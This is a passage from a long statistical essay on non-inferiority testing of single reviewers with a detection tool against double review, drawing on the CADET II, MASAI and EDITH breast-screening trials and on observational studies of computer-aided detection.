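The margin so far has been absolute, measured in percentage points, whereas a relative margin limits the ratio of the two sensitivities. The firm's ratio is 358 ÷ 370 = 0.968, with a 95% interval from about 0.932 to 1.004. The assisted reviewer therefore also fails a relative margin of 5%, which requires the lower limit to exceed 0.95. The two margins are nearly equal at high sensitivities, since 5% of 92.5 is 4.6 points, but they differ more when the benchmark is low. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound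 for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* compares two imaging methods that researchers expected to detect significant cancer in about 30% of patients, and allows an absolute loss of five points. A fall from 30% to 25% would mean missing one in six of those cancers.

The 12 errors that nobody found affect neither the ratio nor its interval, so a firm can test a relative margin without rechecking everything that passed.

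Fixing the margin in advance matters on either scale, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that the result meets. With a seven-point margin, the firm's failed test would have passed. For the same reason, the European Medicines Agency rarely accepts a claim of non-inferiority from a trial that was designed to show superiority and failed.

### How many true targets a test needs

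Let ψ be the share of true targets that are discordant. If the two arrangements are in fact equally sensitive, a paired study needs approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² · ψ ÷ Δ²

true targets. Here *z*₁ is 1.96, for a 2.5% risk of a false claim, and *z*₂ is 0.84, for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority. With 12% discordant targets and a five-point margin,

*n* = 7.84 × 0.12 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 376.

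Summaries without errors don't count toward this number. If one summary in 20 contains an error, the firm needs about 7,500 summaries. If only 0.8% contain one, roughly the rate of cancer in breast screening, it needs about 47,000. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples both figures.

The firm had 400 errors and still failed, partly because the formula assumes that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is *L*, the requirement becomes

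*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² · (ψ − *L*²) ÷ (Δ − *L*)².

A true loss of one point raises the number of errors needed from 376 to about 590, and a study that stopped at 376 would have only a 61% chance of success. To show that a true loss of three points is tolerable, the firm would need more than 2,300 errors, or about 290,000 items at an error rate of 0.8%.

The simple formula also slightly underestimates the sample size needed. Under the prostate protocol's assumptions of 10% discordant results, a five-point margin and 80% power, it gives 314 patients. The researchers planned for 350, using a method that accounts for the larger standard error when the true loss equals the margin. By the same method, the firm would need a sample of about 407 errors.

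ψ is the hardest input to guess. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, give its range for any two sensitivities. For the firm's sensitivities, it runs from 3%, if the pair catches every error the assisted reviewer catches, to 16.4%, if the two arrangements' misses are unrelated. The more often both arrangements miss the same errors, the smaller the study can be. Stark and colleagues propose estimating ψ again partway through, without revealing which arrangement is ahead, and report that this does not increase false claims. The European Medicines Agency, however, advises against even blinded re-estimation in non-inferiority comparisons unless researchers use special methods to control that risk.

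### The same items, or separate groups

In a paired design, the single reviewer with the tool and the two independent reviewers judge the same items, so neither arrangement gets an easier batch. A parallel randomised design assigns each item to one arrangement at random, which balances the batches only on average. Stark and colleagues prefer pairing where it is feasible and ethical, because comparing results on the same item removes some of the variation.

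If both arrangements have a sensitivity of 92.5%, a parallel study needs about 435 true targets in each group, or 870 in all, against 376 for a paired study. If 0.8% of items are true targets, the parallel study needs 109,000 items and the paired study 47,000. The saving in labour is proportionally smaller, with about 141,000 readings for the paired study against 163,000 for the parallel one, because the paired study needs three people to read each item, while the parallel study needs two for half the items and one for the rest. Pairing saves much more where establishing the truth about each item is expensive.

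The choice of design can also affect how reviewers behave. In a paired study where findings from either arrangement are acted on, the assisted reviewer knows that two colleagues are reading the same items and that a miss will probably do no harm. This could make the reviewer less careful or more willing to pass doubtful items. In parallel groups, the assisted reviewer's decision determines what happens to the item, as it would in ordinary work.

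Only separate groups can show the later consequences of each arrangement. If double reading finds a cancer that the assisted reader missed, the woman gets treatment, and nobody learns how the miss would have affected her. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* illustrates a compromise with a trial of two fertility tests. Every woman had both tests, and when the results disagreed, one was chosen at random to guide her care. In cancer screening, this design would leave half the disputed cancers without immediate follow-up, but it might be acceptable for low-stakes summaries.

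### Reviewers as well as items

All the calculations above treat the 400 errors as independent pieces of evidence. They aren't independent if one assisted reviewer handled them all, because that person's skill or carelessness would shift all the results in the same direction. Such a study is enough for a firm that will only ever employ that reviewer, but not for a general claim about people who use the tool.

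Suppose several assisted reviewers share the work, and the results for two errors handled by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05. Under the standard adjustment for clustering, the firm cannot reach 80% power with fewer than 19 reviewers, however many summaries they check. With 40 reviewers, it needs about 670 errors, or 17 each. Adding reviewers therefore raises power more than giving each reviewer more summaries. In *Power and sample size requirements for non-inferiority*, Nam (2011) derived formulas for clustered pairs and likewise found that cluster size has only a secondary effect on power.

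### A reference standard made from the reviewers' own decisions

The firm's figures depend on someone having independently established which of the 8,000 summaries contain an error. That is expensive, so it is tempting to use reviewers' existing decisions instead. The next table shows the same work measured against different reference standards, excluding false alarms.

| What counts as a true error | Number | Double review | Assisted single review |
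|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found by a separate check of every summary | 400 | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Errors that either arrangement found | 388 | 95.4% | 92.3% |
| Errors that double review found | 370 | 100% | 91.9% |
| Errors that the assisted reviewer found | 358 | 95.0% | 100% |

If double review is the reference standard, its decisions are correct by definition. The 18 errors that only the assisted reviewer caught then count as false alarms, and a gap of three points grows to eight. If the assisted reviewer's decisions are the reference standard, the gap reverses. For a high quality rating, Azavedo and colleagues therefore required that the reference standard exclude the method under test, and that the people judging the result of either one not know the result of the other.

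It is fairer to measure each arrangement against all the targets that either one found. Researchers use this measure, called "relative sensitivity", when follow-up is incomplete. The British study of 6,111 examinations used it. But it overstates both arrangements' performance because it leaves out the targets that everyone missed. A random check of passed items can find those, though slowly. If no one marked about 7,000 of the firm's summaries, checking 700 of them would find about one of the 12 hidden errors.

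### Test sets that make the arrangements look alike

If the firm adds 200 obvious errors to the test and both arrangements find them all, the sensitivities rise to 95% and 93%, the difference shrinks to −2.0 points, and the interval becomes −4.3 to +0.3. The assisted reviewer now meets the five-point margin without doing anything differently. Adding 200 errors so obscure that nobody finds them produces the same difference and interval, although the sensitivities fall to about 62% and 60%. With a relative margin, the obscure errors wouldn't change the result, because they leave the ratio at 0.968, but the obvious ones still would, because they raise the ratio to 0.979 and its lower limit above 0.95.

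Researchers often enrich a test set with targets because the test would otherwise need 47,000 items. The practice is defensible if the added targets are as hard as those in ordinary work, or if the analysis reweights them. Azavedo and colleagues nonetheless classed studies with selected or enriched samples as low quality.

The European Medicines Agency uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Careless work tends to make a superiority trial fail but may help a non-inferiority trial succeed, because random errors in the reference standard and mix-ups between groups tend to make the review arrangements look alike. Poor performance by the two independent reviewers also lowers the benchmark. Where ethics allow, the agency prefers to guard against these problems by adding a third group that receives a placebo. In a study of human review, the equivalent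 is one reviewer without the tool. If the pair doesn't clearly outperform that reviewer, the study has little power to show that any alternative is worse than double review.

Reviewers who know that they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. If everyone improves equally, the comparison is still valid. But the main worry about assisted single review is that people will stop looking hard at unflagged items after months of routine, and they are unlikely to do that during a test they know about. Hiding known errors in ordinary work would give a more realistic result.

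### Sensitivity and specificity together

Accepting every flag could close much of the three-point gap, so the study also needs a margin for specificity. The claim should be accepted only if the reviewer meets both margins.

If the sensitivity and specificity tests each have 80% power, the chance of passing both is only about 64%. Stark and colleagues describe the convention of planning each test at 90% power to bring the overall chance to about 80%. When errors are rare, the specificity test usually adds little to the sample needed, since 7,500 summaries include more than 7,000 clean ones, so the number of true errors still determines the size of the study.

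Special methods exist for small samples. In *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, Shan, Amei and Young (2015) calculated that the ordinary large-sample method gave a false-claim rate of 12.9% instead of the intended 5% when there were 20 targets, 20 clean items and margins of five points. With 50 of each, the rate was still 8.2%. Their exact method corrects this, but it sets the error rates of the sensitivity and specificity tests so that their product is 5%, which allows about 22% for each. An arrangement with excellent specificity and an unacceptable loss of sensitivity could then pass about one time in five. Running each test at 5% avoids this problem.

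### What a study should report

The current checklist for randomised trials, CONSORT 2025, asks researchers to state whether they are testing superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. Non-inferiority trials also have a separate, older extension, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* recommends using the existing version until the two are aligned. That version is the 2012 extension by Piaggio and colleagues, announced in the EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013). According to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, the extension has asked researchers since its first edition in 2006 to report the margin, how it was chosen, the sample-size calculation and whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided.

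Paired accuracy studies fall under STARD, the reporting standard for diagnostic tests. Its newest extension is *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). The general STARD checklist from the EQUATOR Network already includes confidence intervals, sources of bias and the intended role of the test. For a flagging tool, that role would include when the reviewer sees the flags.

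A firm that checks summaries can follow these guidelines with little effort, though they weren't written for such firms. It should also publish the four counts behind its two sensitivities, here 340, 30, 18 and 12. Given only 92.5% and 89.5%, a reader can't work out the number of discordant targets or calculate the interval, and so can't apply a stricter margin than the firm chose.

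## Randomised trials in cancer screening

The second Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial (CADET II), an English trial published in 2008, tested the firm's question in mammography by comparing how many cancers one reader found with detection software and how many two readers found without it. Its results provide three of the four paired counts. They don't include the number of cancers that both arrangements missed, which a later Swedish trial, MASAI, used as its main outcome.

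### CADET II: one reader with flags against two readers

The researchers enrolled 31,057 women who came for routine screening in Manchester, Coventry and Nottingham in 2006 and 2007. The mammograms were on film, so staff scanned them for the software to analyse. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (*NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, 2008), 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight specially trained radiographers read the mammograms. All had at least six years' experience.

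*Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Detection in Women Undergoing Screening Mammography*, a copy of the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the two procedures. In double reading, two people judged each mammogram independently and a third settled disagreements. In assisted reading, one person examined the mammogram unaided, looked again with the software's flags, and then decided whether to call the woman back. Readers who disagreed with the software could consult a colleague, so some assisted readings may have involved a second person. Fiona Gilbert, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie that services using the software should use arbitration to keep recall rates low, which suggests that the trial's readers didn't do so routinely.

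The researchers allocated women at random in the ratio 1:1:28. Double reading alone went to 1,152 women, assisted reading alone to 1,182, and both to the remaining 28,723, of whom 28,204 had usable results. Despite the randomisation, CADET II is in effect a paired study with two small groups attached. Such groups could show whether readers behave differently when nobody else is checking the same films, but these were far too small to do so. Double reading found 12 cancers in its group and assisted reading found eight. The ratio of the assisted-reading detection rate to the double-reading rate is 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.6.

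*Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading* (2010), a follow-up analysis, reports that among women whose mammograms were read under both arrangements, 170 cancers led to a call-back under both. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Assisted reader found it | Assisted reader missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading found it | 170 | 29 | 199 |
| Double reading missed it | 28 | Unknown | |
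| Total | 198 | | 227 known cancers |

Double reading found 199 (87.7%) of the 227 known cancers, and the assisted reader found 198 (87.2%). But 57 of the cancers, a quarter of the total, were found by only one of the two methods, which makes the comparison much less precise than the similar totals suggest. The 95% interval for the difference (assisted reader minus double reading), calculated from these counts, runs from −7.0 to +6.1 percentage points. The published interval, which Azavedo and colleagues reproduce, is slightly wider, from −7.4 to +6.6.

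Whether that is good enough depends on the equivalence margin. The researchers designed CADET II as an equivalence trial, but neither its abstract nor its registry entry states the margin. Some of the same researchers had set a limit in an earlier study. Gilbert, Astley Theodossiadis and McGee (2004), in *Design of a retrospective study of computer-aided detection in mammographic screening*, planned to have readers re-read old mammograms with the software and test whether their sensitivity was at most 10% below that of the original two readers. Even that margin required 15,000 mammograms, and the study had funding for only 10,000.

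If the limit in 2008 was also 10%, CADET II met it, whether the 10% means percentage points or a share of the pair's sensitivity, since the ratio of the two sensitivities has an interval from about 0.92 to 1.07. The trial was too small to meet a five-point limit. With a quarter of the cancers discordant, the sample-size formula gives about 790 cancers, which would require screening nearly 100,000 women at this trial's detection rate.

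A ten-point margin is generous for this task. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading did. Among 28,204 women, that comes to about 12 cancers, or 5.5 points of sensitivity. An assisted reader could therefore miss all the extra cancers that a second reader finds, and more, and still fall within the margin. Even the confidence interval that CADET II obtained is compatible with the software having no effect. The trial had no group with one unaided reader, which would have helped to settle this. Its readers did examine the films unaided before they saw the flags, so their first decisions could in principle show what the flags added, but the abstract gives only their final decisions.

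### What the two arrangements missed

The trial can't separate the contribution of the software's flags from that of an extra reading. The assisted reading found 28 cancers that double reading missed, but it was also a third human look at the same films, and a third look without software would have found some of those cancers too. Similarly, the 57 discordant cancers are weak evidence that software and people make different mistakes, because two separate pairs of human readers would also disagree about some cancers.

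The follow-up analysis gives a better clue. For each cancer, two of three experienced radiologists re-examined the original films and agreed on how it looked, and the researchers checked whether the software had marked it.

| Main feature of the cancer | Share of the 227 cancers | Share that the software marked |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 66% | 87% |
| Microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) | 25% | 100% |
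| Parenchymal deformity (distorted breast tissue) | 6% | 50% |
| Asymmetric density | 3% | 80% |

Double reading did better on parenchymal deformities, which the software marked least often. This would be expected if the assisted reader depended on the flags to recover misses. The assisted reader did better on asymmetric densities. Both differences rest on very few women, since 6% of 227 is about 14 cancers and 3% is about seven. For masses and microcalcifications, which made up nine in ten of the cancers, the analysis found no difference.

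The software marked about 88% of the known cancers, weighted by how common each feature was, yet the assisted reader found one fewer cancer than the pair of readers. Many of the marks may have been on cancers that the reader had already seen, or readers may have rejected correct marks. They had reason to be sceptical, since such software usually makes two false marks per examination and 400 false marks for every true one, according to Azavedo and colleagues.

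The clearest difference was in false alarms. The assisted reader called back 3.9% of women and the pair 3.4%, a difference of about 140 women, with no gain in cancers found. The interval for the difference in recall rates, 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, excludes zero. Azavedo and colleagues nevertheless list the difference in specificity, 96.9% against 97.4%, as not significant. This is hard to reconcile with the recall rates, because the two arrangements found almost the same number of cancers, so nearly all the extra call-backs must have been false alarms.

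Arbitration may explain part of the gap. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, a third reader or a pair of readers settled disagreements in double reading. Double reading could therefore filter out doubtful call-backs, which assisted reading largely could not. The additional call-backs also cost money. In *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) calculated that assisted reading would cost more than the second reader it replaced.

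CADET II is good evidence that one very experienced reader using 2006 software found about as many cancers as two such readers. It is much weaker evidence that nothing was lost, and little evidence of how less experienced readers or the software now on sale would perform.

### Interval cancers as an outcome

The 87.7% and 87.2% are both too high, because the 227 cancers include only those that at least one arrangement found. The trial's researchers acknowledged this in their paper, as AuntMinnie reported. Data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next, were not yet available for all the women. The researchers added that the gap between the arrangements would stay the same, since both had missed the same interval cancers. This is true of the number of cancers found, which would still differ by one however many interval cancers were diagnosed.

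Counting interval cancers can reveal cancers that everyone missed, because the count doesn't depend on either arrangement's decisions. It also guards against rewarding an arrangement for finding slow-growing cancers that would never have troubled the patient. Finding many of these raises the detection rate but doesn't reduce the number of women who develop symptoms after an all-clear. Interval cancers also matter to patients in their own right, because they tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

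Only separate groups can show a difference in interval cancers, because an interval cancer in a woman who had both readings counts against both equally. The groups must also be very large, because fewer than two women in 1,000 have an interval cancer.

Comparing interval cancer rates can also understate a difference in missed cancers, because many interval cancers grew after the screen or were invisible on it, and no reader could have found them. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the preceding mammogram. The rest dilute the comparison, much as errors too obscure for anyone to find would dilute the firm's test. Suppose 93 women in one group develop interval cancers, and a quarter of these cancers, about 23, were clearly visible at screening. If another arrangement produces 20% more interval cancers,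 about 19, all of the extra ones would presumably be visible cancers that it missed, since it can't affect the invisible ones. Its misses among visible cancers would be 42 rather than 23, an increase of about 80%.

### MASAI: a lower workload without more interval cancers

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial used this outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its full results. The researchers randomised 105,934 Swedish women, half to standard double reading and half to software-supported reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

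The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations with over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. They had also marked regions on earlier mammograms where radiologists had missed a visible cancer, so the software had some chance to learn to detect cancers that people overlook.

One radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first without and then with the software's marks on suspicious regions. They were told to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the alarm was obviously false. Lång and colleagues reported results for the first 39,996 women in the software group as a safety check. These women divided as follows.

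| Risk score | Women | Human readers | Marks on the image | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 |
| No score (software failed) | 306 | Two | No | 0 |

MASAI therefore tested triage combined with flags. One reader read the mammograms of 92% of the women, while two readers read those of the 7% in whom 85% of the cancers were found. The trial gives no direct evidence on whether one reader with the software could replace two readers on the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

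Over two years of follow-up, the software group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 1.76. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts as 82 among 53,043 women and 93 among 52,872. The rate ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, as the researchers' preset 20% margin required.

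The trial only just met the margin. By the usual approximation, 84 interval cancers in the software group instead of 82 would have pushed the limit past 1.20. Lång and colleagues had expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power. At the control group's actual rate, however, a trial of this size had slightly less than a one-in-four chance of meeting the margin if the two arrangements were equally good. For an 80% chance, the software would have had to reduce interval cancers by more than a fifth. The trial met the margin because the software group did better than the controls, whether through real benefit, luck or both.

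News coverage overstated the result. ecancer reported that software-supported screening "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and the test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.41. The software group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive. Their consistent direction is reassuring, but they add less evidence than they seem to because they are overlapping subsets of the same 175 cancers.

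The margin allows a 20% increase in interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women. Lång and colleagues say they set it by considering interval cancers together with reading workload. This is understandable for a screening service short of radiologists, but it makes the definition of "no worse" depend partly on the expected saving in workload, a practice the European Medicines Agency advises against in drug trials.

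### Why sensitivity rose so much more than interval cancers fell

The other results look much stronger. Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was 80.5% (338 of 420) in the software group and 73.8% (262 of 355) in the control group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Within two years, 420 cancers were found in the software group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should give two groups of nearly equal size about the same number. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves a difference of 65. Some of these 65 may be cancers that the control group's readers will find at the next screen, in which case the software found them early. Others may be harmless growths that would otherwise never have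 been detected, and chance may account for a few.

These 65 cancers raise the software group's sensitivity because they are counted in both the numerator and the denominator. If the software group had had as many cancers as the control group (355) and missed 82 of them, its sensitivity would have been 76.9%, three percentage points above the control group's instead of nearly seven. The interval cancer rate is therefore a safer basis for claims about missed cancers, and it was similar in the two groups.

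Among the first 80,000 women, screening found 184 invasive cancers in the software group and 165 in the control group. It also found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, in the software group and 38 in the control group. More than half of the software group's additional cancers were therefore in situ, the kind more likely to be harmless, though some do become dangerous. Lång and colleagues expected later screening rounds to clarify which explanation is right. If the software mainly finds cancers sooner, the control group should catch up.

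### Why 73.8% is not worse than 87.7%

Double reading had a sensitivity of 87.7% in CADET II and 73.8% in MASAI. The trials used different denominators, so these figures do not show that the English pairs were better. CADET II divided by the cancers that either arrangement had found, while MASAI included those that surfaced later.

If the 28,204 English women had developed interval cancers at the rate of MASAI's control group, there would have been about 50. Adding these to the 227 cancers lowers double reading's sensitivity from 87.7% to 71.8%, and the assisted reader's from 87.2% to 71.5%. This adjustment is crude, because the English women were mostly 50 to 70 and had film mammograms every three years, while the Swedish women were 40 to 80 and had digital ones every one to two years. But it shows that the denominator alone could account for the whole gap.

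The same 50 cancers illustrate how wrong it can be to assume that misses are independent. If the two arrangements in CADET II had missed cancers independently, the paired counts would imply that both missed only about five (29 × 28 ÷ 170). If only 20% to 30% of the 50 were clearly visible at screening, both arrangements missed 10 to 15 visible cancers.

### What MASAI implies for a single reader

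The software group needed 46,345 readings for its first 39,996 women, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Second readings for scores of 10 made up only 2,875 of the software group's total, and without them the reduction would have been about 48%. Since most of the cancers were in that small group, removing the second reader there would put many detections at risk while saving very little labour.

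It is uncertain how many more cancers MASAI's software group would have missed with only one reader throughout. In the meta-analysis, a second reader added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, the software group would have found about 18 fewer cancers with one reader, or 226 instead of 244, which is still more than the 203 found in the control group. This gives some reason to think that one reader with modern software could match two readers without it, at least for cancers found at screening. But the estimate comes from older programmes, and the calculation assumes that the remaining reader would work the same way alone, whereas MASAI's readers knew that someone else would also look at the most suspicious images.

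The single reader's contribution is hard to judge for mammograms with low scores. Readers found about one cancer per 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. About a quarter of the call-backs among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women reported, such as a lump, so these reports may have contributed more than the readers did to finding a few of the 36 cancers in this group. The trial shows that this arrangement as a whole didn't lead to a large increase in interval cancers, but not how many cancers the readers would have missed if they had skipped the low scores.

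Lång and colleagues also designed the software group so that the score would influence readers, making them less inclined to call a woman back if it was low and more inclined if it was high. They saw no sign of harm, since false alarms were equally common in both groups, but they warned that readers could come to rely on the software too much over time. The similar rate of false alarms is weak evidence against over-reliance, because a reader who trusts a low score too readily will miss cancers without raising more false alarms.

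MASAI provides limited evidence about independent double review for two reasons. First, the second reader in both groups could see the first reader's decision. If this makes second readers less careful, as the Dutch comparison of blinded and unblinded reading suggests, MASAI's benchmark was lower than it would have been with independent readers. Second, all the reading took place at one centre, by 16 radiologists, most of them experienced. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This spread skill fairly evenly between the groups, but the 16 are a small sample of the radiologists who might use such software.

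### EDITH: a larger test now under way

A British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), should help with the last problem. Its entry in the public trial registry ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a planned enrolment of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that recruitment began in Cambridge in November 2026. This was about six months later than planned.

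The researchers allocate whole clinic days at random, so all the women screened at a centre on a given day have the same arrangement. There are three, in equal proportions:

- Two people read each mammogram, as in ordinary British screening.
- One person reads each mammogram, and the software then looks for cancers that the person may have missed. It replaces the second reader.
- The software scores each mammogram first. One person reads those with a low score and two read those with a high score, all knowing the software's assessment.

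In both software arrangements, disagreements about whether to call a woman back go to human arbitration, and in the third arrangement mammograms with the very highest scores always do. EDITH will test one arrangement in which the tool has a vote and another that is a form of triage. Neither gives a single reader the final say on every mammogram, although the second arrangement comes close, because an unaided reader works alone unless the software's result differs from theirs. Another person then settles the disagreement, whereas in assisted single review the same reader would decide. The arbiter may judge differently a cancer that the first reader saw and dismissed.

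EDITH has two primary outcomes, which are treated differently in the registry entry. The recall rate is tested for non-inferiority, with the software arrangements allowed to add at most two call-backs per 1,000 women. The researchers agreed this margin with patient and public representatives. It is strict by the standard of the earlier trials. The software in CADET II added five call-backs per 1,000 and would have failed. Among MASAI's first 80,000 women, the increase was only about one per 1,000, but the confidence interval reached about three, so the result would not have been precise enough to show non-inferiority.

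EDITH tests for superiority in cancer detection. Its registry entry lists one cancer per 1,000 women as a clinically meaningful difference, a figure taken from MASAI, but gives no non-inferiority margin for detection. If one reader with software finds exactly as many cancers as two readers, the trial will not have shown superiority, and there will be no agreed standard for calling the two arrangements equal. As worded, the null hypothesis even includes a loss of up to one cancer per 1,000, which is one cancer in eight at a detection rate of eight per 1,000. Registry entries are often loosely phrased, and the figure may be the difference that the trial is large enough to detect. Still, a service that wants to save labour needs to know whether detection falls by an unacceptable amount, and the researchers could set a margin for that before they see any results.

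EDITH should be able to answer the question if they do. With 220,000 women in each arrangement and eight cancers per 1,000, the ratio of two detection rates would have a 95% interval of roughly 7% either way, or somewhat more after allowing for women being grouped by clinic day. CADET II achieved nearly the same precision with 28,204 women because each woman had both readings, so the number of cancers couldn't differ between groups. EDITH needs about 15 times as many women for a two-way comparison, but its separate groups will also allow a comparison of interval cancers.

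Each centre uses one software product, chosen at random from those approved for the trial; NHS England says that the researchers have tested four. If one product appears to do better, the reason could be its centres' readers or equipment. The researchers therefore plan a separate study towards the end of the trial to compare the products' accuracy on mammograms from the trial. They will also record how readers behave, including how long they have been working and how many mammograms they read in a batch. The researchers could use those records to check whether readers become less careful as they gain practice, which neither CADET II nor MASAI was designed to measure.

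Recruitment is due to continue until late 2028. The main analysis will take place before the interval cancers are known. The final analysis will take place only after the women have had another screen or more than three years of follow-up.

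## Screening programmes observed outside randomised trials

By the time CADET II appeared in 2008, American radiologists had been using computer-aided detection for about ten years, and two large studies of ordinary practice had reached opposite conclusions about it. In studies like these, the clinics decide which mammograms get the software, so a difference in results may come from the readers, the women screened or the year of screening rather than the software.

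### The older software in American practice

Matthew Gromet's results favoured the software. He analysed 231,221 screening mammograms that his own group in Charlotte, North Carolina, read between 2001 and 2005. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports that two radiologists read every mammogram until 2003, when the group switched to one radiologist with the software. The same nine radiologists did the first of the two readings for 112,413 mammograms and read another 118,808 with the software.

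| Arrangement | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 4.12 | 81.4% |
| Both readers | 11.9% | 4.46 | 88.0% |
| One reader with the software | 10.6% | 4.20 | 90.4% |

Yee labels the middle row "second reader", but the row appears to give the combined result, because Gromet reports a higher recall rate for double reading than for single reading with the software.

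The sensitivities probably make the software look better than it was. While two people read every mammogram, a cancer that only the second reader found counted as a miss by the first. After the switch, there was no second reader to find such cancers, so they counted as misses only if they came to light soon afterwards. If none of them had, the first reader's measured sensitivity would have been 87% without any change in skill.

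Detection rates avoid this problem. By that measure, the software made up for about a quarter of the extra cancers the second reader had found (0.08 of 0.34 per 1,000). This estimate is uncertain because each arrangement found only about 500 cancers. The ratio of the assisted reader's detection rate to the pair's is 0.94 (95% interval about 0.83 to 1.07), so the software may have fully replaced the second reader or contributed nothing.

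Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, found that the software made reading less accurate. Their data covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in three states, each read by one person. Only seven facilities used the software, and it was involved in only 7% of the readings, as Yee notes. After those seven adopted it, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which chance could easily explain, and the detection rate hardly changed. The roughly 30,000 assisted readings included many false alarms but only about 130 detected cancers, so the study is much better evidence about specificity than about sensitivity.

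*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and 130,000 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, specificity was almost identical, and the detection rate in both groups was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Among radiologists who had read both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it, although the confidence interval for that ratio, 0.29 to 0.97, only just excludes no difference.

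### Why a tool can match a second reader in a trial and fail in use

Part of the conflict with CADET II arises because the studies made different comparisons. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, cite a survey of 257 American radiologists in which 72% did not use double reading for screening. Fenton and Lehman therefore compared the assisted reader with one unaided reader, not with two as in CADET II. CADET II's result is compatible with software that has no effect, so such software could have produced both findings. This explanation is well supported, but it accounts only for the missing benefit, not for the fall in accuracy.

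False marks might explain the fall in specificity. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* cites a British study in which the older software made 1.59 false marks per examination. The extra biopsies in Fenton's study are consistent with readers sometimes accepting a false mark. Masud and colleagues also describe a small study in which recalls rose by 11% when radiologists used the software. But Lehman found no loss of specificity, so false marks did not have this effect everywhere.

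It is harder to show that readers learned to ignore the marks. In the same small study, five radiologists looked at 267 cases and spent an average of 23 seconds longer on each when they used the software, yet it changed their conclusion in only five cases. They may have ignored the marks, or they may have considered them and sensibly dismissed most, since nearly all marks are false. Gromet's radiologists had read an average of 13,201 mammograms with the software and Fenton's only 821. Critics of Fenton's study took this as a sign that new users need time to learn which marks to dismiss. None of these studies reported how readers responded to individual marks on cancers, which laboratory experiments on false flags can measure.

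There is good evidence that sites adopting the software differed from the others. By 2008, private offices used it for 81% of screening mammograms and hospitals for 70%. Adopting it could also be profitable, because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid about $7 extra per image and private insurers more than $20. In Fenton's study, different radiologists read with and without the software. However, nobody has shown that these differences caused the poor results. Lehman's comparison of the same radiologists with and without the software is evidence against that explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because a radiologist may have used the software at one facility and not at another, with different patients.

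None of this slowed adoption much. The share of digital screening mammograms read with the software rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, and a 2016 telephone survey found that 92% of American practices had it.

### Modern software in live care

The software in recent studies makes far fewer false marks. The version Google tested in Britain made 0.12 per examination, less than a tenth of the older figure.

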